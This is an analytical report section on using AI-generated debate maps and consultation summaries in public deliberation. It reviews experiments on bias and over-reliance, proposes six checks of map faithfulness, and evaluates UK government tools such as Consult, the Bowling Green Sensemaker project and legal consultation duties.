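The use of AI may also discourage people from taking part before they have seen any map. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent the German adult population. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, three done by AI and three by humans, and said how interested they would be in taking part. When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations), and the quality people expected was about 0.22 standard deviations lower.

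They were particularly reluctant to have AI summarise content, highlight and structure arguments, or combine opinions, which are the main tasks in making a debate map. They did not mind AI checking facts. The penalty was largest among people who saw AI as risky and of little benefit to society, and it mostly disappeared among people with the opposite attitudes.

Experience with AI may make people more accepting of it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and those in the ArgumentBot experiments made about as many arguments whether or not the bot was labelled as AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about hypothetical events, so people who gave lower ratings would not always refuse a real invitation. But people have to decide whether to attend before they can try the AI. If those who distrust AI stay away, an assembly loses the members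 most likely to question its map.

People can also trust these tools too much. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the Habermas Machine study. They argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, although its results depended on design choices such as how to combine the rankings. A group could accept a compromise because a machine wrote it, even though another voting rule might have produced a different compromise.

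### What the experiments have in common

The table sorts the experiments by who made the map or summary, how balanced it was and what participants did with it:

| Experiment | Made by | Balance | Participants' role | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and Sharma | People | One side | Read it | Less partisan bias, some persuasion |
| Rieger and colleagues | People | Both sides | Read it | No significant effect on recall |
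| Vuk and colleagues | People, with a model choosing what to show | Added missing arguments | Read it while talking | More arguments in most conditions |
| *Consensus or Diversity?* | A model | Added missing views, or sought common ground | Read it while talking | More moderate groups with missing views, mixed results with common ground |
| Tessler and colleagues | A model | Sought the whole group's approval | Read it and criticised it | Opinions moved closer together |
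| Xu and colleagues | AI | One side | Read it | Attitudes moved towards the summary |
| Heseltine and colleagues | AI | Summarised a discussion | Read it and commented | Better comments, less engagement |
| Govers and colleagues | AI | Gave the main views or the percentages | Read it with the comments | False balance or more conformity |
| Morrell and colleagues | Participants, with software | Depended on participants | Built it or voted | No significant drop in negative feelings |

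The two best-supported findings are that one-sided summaries shift people's attitudes and that supplying missing arguments brings more of those arguments into a conversation. Both come from large, preregistered experiments. The evidence that maps make people fairer is much weaker because it comes mainly from one pilot study about one argument.

The table does not show that automatic maps are worse than human-made ones. A large experiment tested slanted AI summaries, but nobody ran the same kind of test on slanted summaries written by people. The Habermas Machine experiment compared a model with human writers on the same task, and the model did slightly better.

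### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have given some members of a real assembly an accurate automatic map and others a flawed one. The jumbled border-wall diagram is the closest example of a flawed map, but it covered a single argument and its readers did not deliberate. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether people who discuss a flawed map correct its errors or spread them.

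One reason for the gap is the number of people required. Members of a group influence one another, so the researcher has to assign whole groups to each map, and ten people at one table provide less evidence than ten people who never met. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each map is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

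where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between groups. If d is 0.25, as in the search experiment, with tables of eight and a ρ of 0.1, each map needs about 427 people. The whole experiment would need 107 tables, and an assembly of 100 people has only 12 or 13. Tables in a real assembly also report to one another, so the effects of the two maps would soon mix.

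An online experiment would be much easier. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a different kind of help, an AI that prompts people to reflect before they talk. It randomly assigned participants to reflect with the AI, reflect on their own or watch an irrelevant video, then put them into groups of three that included at least one supporter and one opponent of a policy. The groups in which everyone finished included 1,173 people. With groups of three and the same assumptions as above, about 900 people would be enough to compare an accurate map, a flawed map and no map.

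In a debate about hunting, the flawed map could leave out comment F. The researcher could then count how many groups thought of consulting hunting communities on their own and how many recommended it. Organisers of a real assembly could not let members vote based on a map they knew to be wrong, so they would have to hand out the accurate one before the vote. Recording members' views before and after the correction would show whether it came too late.

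## Checking a map before deliberators rely on it

Organisers should look for flaws in a map before they hand it out, because they cannot count on deliberators to correct them. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that governments using AI to listen to people should stay faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace statements to the evidence, let the people represented contest the result, and connect it clearly to decisions. The six checks below test the first four of these standards. Each check tests for a different kind of fault, so a map can pass one and fail the next.

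### Check 1: follow statements back to their sources

The checker splits the map into single claims, reads the contributions behind each one and counts the claims that those contributions don't support. For example, "Hunters want to feed their families and protect rural jobs" contains two claims, and comment D supports only the first. If the map is long, a random sample of claims gives a rough error rate. If three of 60 sampled claims lack support, the share of unsupported claims in the whole map is probably between 1% and 14%. A language model can do a first pass, but AI ratings of summaries have matched people's ratings too poorly for a model to make the final decision.

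Links to the sources make checking much easier. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested a display that links phrases in an AI summary to the matching passages in the original. Twenty people answered deliberately tricky questions about medical-note summaries in which GPT-4 had made errors. They answered 70% correctly with the links and 12.5% without them, and were also faster with the links. They were about equally confident either way, so those without links often did not realise that the summary had misled them. When experts had verified the summaries, the scores were 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

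But a link does not prove that a statement came from the source it points to. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explains that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then find a document that seems to support the answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured how easily citations shift from one passage to another. They had small language models answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again.

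On two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the baseline model switched its citation to the altered passage for about one sentence in seven, although the original passage was still there. In one case, it had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger to show that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon. The rate was only 3% on questions about other web pages, and larger models may do better. But comments in a consultation share a lot of wording, so a statement about the benefits of culling deer could easily be linked to a comment that calls deer culling barbaric.

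Quotations are easier to check because their wording has to match the source. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study on software engineering, the researcher had Claude compare every direct quotation with the transcripts. Claude found several that the draft had credited to the wrong person.

Even correct links can be cherry-picked. Suppose 40 comments mention culling and half of them oppose it. A map could include the claim that people who mention culling think it helps woodland, with links to three comments that say so. All three links would pass a check. The checker should therefore also read about five of the other 37 comments, chosen at random, which would almost certainly include an opponent. Following links also cannot reveal what the map leaves out.

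### Check 2: label a sample without seeing the machine's labels

To check the labels, two people label a random sample from each camp using the same definitions as the software. They compare their labels with the software's, separately for each camp. Where possible, they should identify the camps from something contributors stated, such as a yes-or-no answer on the form. If the error rates differ between camps, the mapmaker can correct the shares as described for frames.

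The people doing the labelling should not see the machine's labels first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Working without suggestions, people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions.

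The suggestions changed the results as well as GPT-4's apparent accuracy. People found four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they worked with them. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. People who saw suggestions were more confident, but no faster. They were paid crowd workers, and experts or community members might be less willing to defer to the machine. Still, an organiser whose staff only approve the machine's labels should not count this as an independent check.

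The model's labels are useful once people have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, and showed annotators the model's output only after they had made an initial judgement. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several cases the model was right and the annotators had missed a clue, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

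This check is weak for rare labels, because a sample of 200 comments may include only two or three examples of such a label. It also misses mistakes built into the definitions, such as a single "nature" label for comments B and C.

### Check 3: search a random sample for missing views

The checker draws 300 contributions at random from everything the organisers received, including any the software discarded as duplicates or as "not an argument". The checker then looks for each contribution's points on the map and lists any that are missing.

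Three hundred is a useful number because, as mentioned earlier, it will probably include any view that at least 1% of contributors expressed. The chance that one random contribution does not contain such a view is 0.99, so the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 = 0.951

As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of including a view at least once, a random sample needs about 3/p comments, where p is the share of contributors who expressed that view. A view expressed by one contributor in 1,000 would require about 3,000 comments.

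The 95% chance applies to each view separately. If 20 views are each held by 1% of contributors, the sample will miss one on average. The figure also depends on the checker noticing the view. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, perhaps because the wording is unusual, the chance falls to 91%. One sighting is enough to put a view on the map, but it is very little evidence of how many people hold it.

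### Sharing the reading between people and software

A random sample wastes some of the checker's time, because most of the comments repeat common points. Software can instead pick out comments that differ from those already read. van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, built a system called HyEnA that works this way:

1. The software shows each reader one comment at a time, choosing comments unlike the ones that the reader has seen. The reader writes down each new argument.
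2. Other people judge whether pairs of these arguments make the same point. The software infers the answer for about 60% of the pairs and groups similar arguments.
3. A language model writes one argument to represent each group.

HyEnA was tested on comments from 26,293 Dutch people about three proposals for relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. For each proposal, five people read 51 comments each, for a total of 765 across all three. Six experts had previously read an estimated 3,000 comments. HyEnA produced 25 of the 30 arguments on the experts' lists and ten others. For example, it missed an argument about herd immunity but added one about young people's physical health.

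van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the experts' sample probably contained no comments making that argument about health. But the experts read roughly 1,000 comments per proposal, which would almost certainly include any view held by 1% of contributors. Either the argument was much rarer than that, or the experts read it and didn't record it. The second possibility is a good reason to have two people carry out check 3.

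HyEnA also did better than an automatic system for key point analysis. Of the comments both had processed, HyEnA matched 34% to an argument, and the automatic system matched 16%. About 80% of HyEnA's matches were correct, compared with 56% of the automatic system's. The comparison favoured HyEnA, because its own software had chosen those comments for their variety. The automatic system dates from 2020, and a current language model would be harder to beat.

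It still makes sense for people and language models to share the work. In his thesis, van der Meer reports that the two make different errors, so each can catch some of the other's. He also acknowledges that it remains difficult to show that such systems lead to better or more diverse discussions.

From each set of five unusual comments, HyEnA's software picks the one that a model rates as the clearest argument. It could easily pass over Comment F in favor of the lawyer's version of the same complaint. A mapmaker who copies HyEnA should add some comments chosen at random to reduce this problem.

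### Check 4: rerun the analysis and compare

Next, the mapmaker repeats the analysis several times, changing one thing each time, such as the order of the comments, the instructions, the number of clusters or the model. A single run can't show how much these choices matter. When van der Meer and colleagues asked an early Llama model which of three arguments was the odd one out, it mostly picked whichever was in a particular position. Newer models are probably less prone to this, but shuffling the comments is easy.

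Combining several runs can also improve the result, as voting across several wordings of a question did for argument classification. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) used a model to write statements that at least 20 of 80 people would rate highly. A single attempt was sometimes poor, but the best of four almost always succeeded, according to the model's predicted ratings.

Findings about the shape of the debate, such as "there are two camps" or "food is the most common theme", should stay on the map only if they appear in every rerun. Applying the same rule to a list of views would be harmful, because it would remove views that some runs miss. If each run has a 60% chance of including F's complaint, the chance that all three runs include it is 0.6³, or about 22%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A view that appears in only one run should therefore stay if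 a person can find it in the comments.

Agreement between different models is weaker evidence that their labels are correct than it seems. In the New York conversations, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) more closely than they matched people's (0.47). Different models can make the same mistakes, and rerunning them will not reveal this.

### Check 5: ask contributors whether the map is fair to them

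The people who wrote the comments are the best judges of what they meant. Organisers can send them the relevant part of the map and ask what is inaccurate, overstated or missing.

Researchers who conduct interviews often do something similar. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), 12 interviewees read a 15-page report on the findings and answered these questions. They generally recognised their own experiences, and the researchers did not change any interpretations. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, four of the five interviewees discussed preliminary findings and contradicted or qualified some of them. The researcher used their comments in the final analysis. People may find it easier to challenge a rough draft than a finished report, which is a reason to ask early, but two small studies are not enough to explain the difference.

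Dembrane's users can make corrections even earlier, while still in the room. The Habermas Machine experiments suggest that corrections matter, since the group statements gave minority opinions more weight after participants criticised the first versions.

Rules for corrections can disadvantage small groups. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting participants challenge three clauses per round, or almost five if they belong to a very small group, but they might need the support of 20% of active participants to force a reconsideration. In one of the paper's examples, 12 of 200 participants advocate for disability access. If all 200 are active, those 12 would need 28 others to join them. It would be fairer to count objections only among the people whose views the clause describes.

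The people who reply may also be unrepresentative. If ten people made F's complaint and each has a 10% chance of answering, there is a 35% chance that none of them will. Organisers can reduce this risk by personally contacting people whose comments were unusual or hard to label. They should also keep the original comment beside any correction, because some people will use the correction to strengthen their case.

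Organisers can't do this check if they don't know how to reach the contributors, as in Ireland's vaping consultation. They can solve this by including an optional email field in the consultation form.

### Check 6: show more than one map, with the doubts marked

Finally, deliberators can receive two maps made in different ways, with notes on where they differ and which statements remain doubtful. If one map had four clusters of hunting comments and the other had two, deliberators would see that the grouping was somebody's choice.

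The evidence for this check is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggests highlighting them. This supports marking where two maps conflict.

However, readers also need to keep trusting the parts of a map that are right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes research on three interventions that made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some cases. The interventions generally failed to make people better at telling when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" could likewise fail to help readers tell which parts of a map to rely on, and they might distrust all of it equally. A specific note, such as "Our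 two readers disagreed about half of the comments under this heading", at least shows them which part to check.

Showing people a second option does not always help either. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw an alternative alongside the AI's suggestion relied on wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no alternative. They seem to have compared two poor choices and taken the better one. Deliberators could do the same with two maps that both omit F.

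It might help if members wrote down the considerations they expect before opening either map. *Contrastive Explanations* cites earlier research finding that people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice once they had made their own decision. Its own experiment did not find this benefit, possibly because the AI argued directly against each person's choice, which a map does not do.

### A guarantee for groups above a certain size

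When an assembly has time for only a few statements, organisers can also test mathematically whether the list ignores a sizeable group. Generative social choice, which condenses opinions into a few statements, builds a list that passes this test. A language model writes possible statements and predicts how each person would rate how well each one captures their view, from 0 (very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally).

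Suppose that the organisers want three statements to represent the six people who commented on hunting. Each statement should then represent two people. The model writes four candidates and predicts these ratings:

| Statement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban hunting for sport but allow it for food | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2. Protect rare species but cull deer where they damage woodland | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
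| 3. Let people who hunt for food carry on | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Consult hunting communities before deciding | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The method scores each statement by its second-highest rating, to find the one that two people rate most highly. Statement 1 scores highest, with 5, so it goes on the list and represents E and A. Among the other four people, statement 2 scores highest, with 4, and represents B and C. Between the remaining two, D and F, statement 3 scores 3 and statement 4 scores 2, so statement 3 completes the list.

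This list satisfies balanced justified representation, the stricter version of justified representation mentioned earlier. Testing a list of k statements for n people involves matching an equal number of people to each statement. The list fails if at least n/k people would all rate the same missing statement at or above a certain level, while all rating their own matched statements below that level. If the organisers had chosen statements 1, 3 and 4, the list would have failed, because B and C both rate statement 2 at 4 or higher and neither rates any of the others above 3.

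F rates the request for consultation 6 but gets a statement about food, which F rates only 3. The rule allows this because the guarantee covers only groups of two or more people, and F is alone.

*Generative Social Choice* tested its method on abortion policy and had a second group of 100 Americans rate the five statements the method produced. With 20 people matched to each statement, 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt did nearly as well, with 78. Abortion is a familiar debate, so a model may be able to produce the main positions from its training data, and the gap could be larger on a local issue.

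The guarantee also assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In the abortion study, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points. The 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice*, calculates how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If the ratings are right but the model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, a group must be 25% larger for the guarantee to cover it. For five statements and 100 people, that means 25 people instead of 20.

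The follow-up also tested an improved method on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green. About 5% of the alternative statements it tried revealed a group that the method's list had ignored, compared with 13% to 37% for four simpler methods. But GPT-4o supplied the ratings, so the test doesn't show whether the residents would have rated the statements the same way.

For important decisions, the original paper sensibly suggests letting people check the model's predictions and have the final say. Participants vote on the list and on statements written by other participants, and the organisers adopt the list only if the votes don't reveal a group it ignores.

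### When the checks take longer than reading everything

Checking can use up much of the time that software saves. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people without suggestions took 54 seconds to label an excerpt from the New York conversations. At that pace, one person would need 75 hours to read 5,000 comments. For check 2, two people labelling the same 400 comments would need a total of 12 hours. Reading 300 comments for check 3 would take four and a half hours, and tracing 60 claims for check 1 might take three hours. The three checks would therefore take about 20 hours, not counting time spent contacting contributors.

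The samples can stay the same size however many comments a consultation receives, so checking is worthwhile when there are many. One person could read 1,000 comments in 15 hours, so in a consultation that small it would make more sense for people to read them all and then use software to look for what they missed.

Assembly members could share some of the work. If 100 members each read three comments, they would finish the sample for check 3 in a few minutes. Several of HyEnA's readers said that reading other people's comments had made them more sympathetic to the issues raised, so the reading might also help prepare members to deliberate.

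Organisers who are short of time should keep checks 1 and 3, because invented claims and missing views can damage any map. Check 2 is essential when the map reports numbers or compares camps. If a check leads to major changes, the next round needs a fresh sample, because the mapmaker will already have fixed the errors in the old one.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
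| A statement has no source, or its source only shares a few words with it | Invented claim, or a link added afterwards | 1 |
| All the sources under a disputed point agree | Cherry-picked links | 1, including comments without links |
| One camp seems to have few reasons, or only vague ones | Software misses more of that camp's arguments | 2, separately for each camp |
| The map contains no testimony or unusual views | Software discarded them or merged them with others | 3 |
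| The number of camps changes when the comments are in a different order | Unstable grouping | 4 |
| Contributors recognise the topic but not their point | Merged views or lost reasons | 5 |
| Deliberators discuss only the map's headings | Too much reliance on one map | 6 |

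## Using maps in government consultations

Government departments have begun to test their maps against human readers, and some have published the results. Many of those published in the UK concern Consult, a tool that sorts consultation responses into themes. The Incubator for AI, a team in central government, built it because the government runs around 600 consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses.

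### How Consult works

A public record from May 2025, DSIT's *Consult*, sets out the steps. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.) A language model, then GPT-4o, did the following:

1. It added background about the proposal to each consultation question.
2. It labelled each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It read batches of responses with the same label and listed their topics.
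4. It merged similar topics and reworded them neutrally.
5. It assigned each response to the topics that fitted and gave a reason.

Because the themes are neutral, officials need the label from step 2 to tell opposing comments such as B and C apart.

Officials edit the list of themes before step 5, and afterwards they can correct the labels on individual responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test, a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, because they needed that detail for their decisions. But they found the editing exhausting, partly because they feared they could not change the themes later.

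They also removed themes they later needed. When they checked the labels, they often had to mark a response as "Other" because no theme fitted. They felt that the model's original, longer list had covered most of these responses, and they advised other departments to change the themes less.

### How Consult compares with people

*Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) reports the largest published test, which used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming disability and health benefits. In the test, 125 people reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and the average F1 score between Consult and the reviewers was 0.816. When two people reviewed the same responses, the F1 score between them was 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with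 one another.

This comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers started from its labels and edited them. Suppose Consult gives comment E the theme "hunting for food", then one reviewer adds "trophy hunting" and another adds "fairness". Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.67 with Consult but only 0.5 with the other reviewer. People who edit the same draft often end up closer to it than to one another, even if the draft is mediocre.

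The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between phases. For responses sent through a campaign website, Consult's F1 in the first phase was about 0.46 with one set of reviewers and 0.42 with the other, slightly below the 0.48 between the two sets. In the second phase, it was about 0.86 with a single set of reviewers. The Incubator for AI describes this as a marked improvement by Consult, but the score may have risen because the later reviewers changed fewer labels.

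The Department for Transport tested its own tool, which it built with The Alan Turing Institute, in both ways. For Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), some people labelled responses without seeing the tool's labels, and others corrected them:

| Test | People saw the software's labels first | F1 between software and people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
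| Consult, benefits reform | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | 0.75 |

The transport tests used different questions, so people deferring to the software doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.93 and 0.75. But the blind score is a better estimate of how often the tool and an independent reader would agree, and it is still respectable. On the questions that several people had labelled, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, or better.

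Press releases can make such comparisons look more impressive. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, used Consult on more than 50,000 responses in 2025. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a DSIT press release, reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, Consult could match both groups only when they matched each other, which was 55% of the time. Its average match with a single group was therefore at most (83 + 55) / 2, or 69%. The notes below the release give a fairer comparison, using F1 scores. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74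 against each other.

### What happens to unusual responses

A tool can score well on average and still handle rare views poorly. In the Scottish consultation, Consult could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. Consult used this label 47 times, while the officials' final labels included it 793 times. Some of the officials' "Other" labels were mistakes or a way to record general opposition, but others marked points missing from the list of themes. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Consult could therefore record a person with an unusual reason as having given none, which might easily happen to the writer of comment F.

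In the benefits consultation, reviewers found that 4.5% of responses raised something outside the listed themes. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% is still about 3,200 of the responses reviewed in the second phase. Reviewers also added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so Consult tended to miss some of the points people made.

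The Incubator for AI argues that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by only half a place on average after people corrected the labels, but that average excludes every theme below 5%. Even common themes can change places. On one Scottish question, Consult found the top theme in 318 responses and the second in 277, but after the officials' corrections the counts were 250 and 329.

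The transport tool looks for rare points separately from the main themes and labels them "golden insights". In the blind test, it found about 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified. Because it can miss themes, officials read a random sample of responses before they approve the list of themes. This reading takes one to five hours per 100 responses.

Both organisations checked whether their tools worked less well for some groups. Reviewers changed Consult's labels for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of responses from those who did not. The Department for Transport found no systematic pattern by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. These results are reassuring, but the transport test used paid online participants, only seven of whom had no formal qualifications. That test could not show how well the tool handles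 responses from people who find writing difficult.

The transport tool also calculates a confidence interval for each theme's share by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses. With 15,000 responses, a share of 20% would have an interval of less than one percentage point either way. But this interval doesn't account for labelling errors, so the real uncertainty is larger. The department's internal guidance sensibly recommends phrases such as "a dominant view" over exact percentages.

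### Time, money and reach

Consult sorted the Water Commission's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers in the other two consultations typically took 19 to 23 seconds per response. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 7% or 8% of the responses in 22 hours. The Commission's team also read responses from stakeholders in detail.

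The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* repeats an early estimate that Consult is 400 times cheaper than existing methods. According to DSIT's record, this estimate came from a labelling test that took Consult three minutes and people six hours. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the whole cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. This figure is more useful for budgeting, because people still have to design the questions, review the themes and write the report. A department that used to read only a sample of responses would save less, because the estimate is based on a comparison with people analysing every response rigorously.

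Consult has now handled 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to *Innovation and prototyping*, part of the government's digital roadmap. All central departments are due to get access from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand currently exceeds capacity, and there is a waiting list (*Consult*, 2026). Local government is trying similar tools. The housing ministry (MHCLG) is supporting a pilot for consultations on local plans, described in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

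### Bowling Green's online town hall

In Bowling Green, Kentucky, both residents and officials received the map. The surrounding Warren County expects to have up to 200,000 residents by 2050. PBS reported that Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, had asked about 100 community leaders to help plan for this growth when Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator, approached him with a new tool called Sensemaker.

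For 33 days in February and March 2025, residents used Polis to post ideas and vote on each other's. Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* reports 7,890 residents, 3,940 unique ideas and 1,034,868 inputs, nearly all of them votes. Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then grouped the ideas by theme, measured agreement on each one and produced a public report, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*. The report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

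Turnout was remarkable for a local plan, equal to about one in ten of the city's residents, although people from the whole county could take part. The average participant gave about 131 inputs, enough to vote on roughly 3% of the ideas. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback. As in any open consultation, participants chose to take part, so the results may not represent the views of the whole county.

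A version of the report, What Could BG Be?, says that AI categorised the ideas and wrote the summary. Its paragraph on equity and inclusion lists goals such as supporting refugees and celebrating cultural diversity, but mentions no disagreement about them. Residents would learn more from the votes about which of these goals were contested.

According to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project*, dozens of county, city and state officials later met to review the project, which also inspired a national one called "We the People". Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* came out in April 2026 and presents the online conversation as part of its foundation. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work, and that 83% of residents surveyed believed the report would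 lead to a better plan. Neither figure measures whether the report was accurate or changed any decisions.

MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said the real test is whether government acts on the results. That test is hard to apply because a county can adopt a popular idea that it would have adopted anyway. Better evidence would be a project that officials added, dropped or changed because of something residents wrote.

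### Four ways to read 63 documents

Consult, the transport tool and Sensemaker all divide the work between people and software differently. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four such arrangements on 63 United Nations documents about AI policy. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, presents their results:

| Method | What it produced | Quotations to check |
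|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest analysis, including unstated assumptions | Yes, from their own reading |
| A statistical model that finds words used together | 14 rough topics | No |
| A custom version of GPT-4 with a written protocol, guided by experts | 713 codes, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes | Yes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to nine | Yes |

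A code here is a short label for a meaningful passage. All four methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security, but the experts noticed implicit relationships that the software missed. The custom GPT-4 gave the best balance of depth and coverage, although it sometimes did not follow instructions or produced spurious output.

People shaped the results of the script, which was meant to be the fully automatic option. It analysed each document separately, so similar themes appeared many times under different names. Turobov and Coyle wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into nine and checked the results. Different rules could have produced different themes.

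Turobov and Coyle conclude that no technical criterion can settle which method to use. Officials have to weigh speed, cost, depth and control, and decide whether to allow documents onto a company's servers. These are governance decisions because they determine what evidence the government acts on and who is accountable for it, and officials would still have to make them with a better model.

The conclusion is right about the final choice, but tests can still rule out some options. The statistical model supplied no quotations, so its results cannot be traced to the source text. Turobov and Coyle themselves recommend the expert-guided method as the default, which is sensible for 63 long documents but would be slow for 50,000 short comments. The number of codes is a poor guide to quality, since 713 codes may include more duplicates or trivial points than 473.

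### What the law requires

In English law, a public body must consult if a statute requires it, if people legitimately expect it, or if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair, as Local Government Lawyer's *Claimant fails in judicial review over SEND review consultation* explains. It must then follow the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent. It must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, explain its reasons well enough for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time for responses, and conscientiously take them into account when it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014.

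The Consultation Institute, which advises organisations on consultation, argues that decision-makers have not met the duty of conscientious consideration if they rely on an AI summary that omits or mischaracterises what people said. It recommends treating AI output as a first draft and checking it against the original responses.

Judges may be more forgiving than this. Ministers have long relied on officials' summaries, which also leave things out. Local Government Lawyer reports a case about a council's traffic orders in which the court found that parts of the consultation could have been better, but that the process would be unlawful only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong" with it as a whole. The court considered separately how the council had dealt with the responses in making its decision. A few mislabelled comments would probably not make a decision unlawful. It would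 be much riskier for the government if a summary hid a point that could change the decision, such as a legal right of F's community to hunt.

In a 2025 ruling on school inspections, the High Court described the duty to consult at a formative stage as interrelated with the duty to consider responses (Goudie, 2025, *Consultation*). An official who has already made up their mind cannot consider responses conscientiously, however good the map is.

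None of these cases was about AI, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a response that only software had read. In its record, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about using AI while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered".

### What contributors should be able to find out

Contributors need more than a lawful process if they are to check how officials used their words. Noveck's standards for AI listening include a clear connection to decisions, which a consulting body can only provide by explaining itself. The writer of comment F could use the following information:

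| What the body publishes | What F's writer could find out |
|---|---|
| The tool, model, instructions and settings | Whether the software had orders to look for testimony as well as arguments |
| The original list of themes and officials' changes | Whether someone merged the complaint about consultation into "tradition" |
| The responses, with personal details removed where necessary | Which themes their own comment received |
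| The official responsible for the reading, and a way to complain | Whom to ask for a correction |
| The decision on each main point, with reasons | Whether the complaint changed anything |

Current practice covers parts of this list. DSIT's record names Consult's model and describes its steps and known risks, and the code is public. The Department for Transport had drafted a similar record for its tool when it published its evaluation. But a record for a tool does not show how officials edited the themes in a particular consultation. Turobov and Coyle suggest a written protocol for every analysis made with a model, including the model's instructions and the rule that each code must have a quotation. The public may not know which tools are in use. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts them all (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

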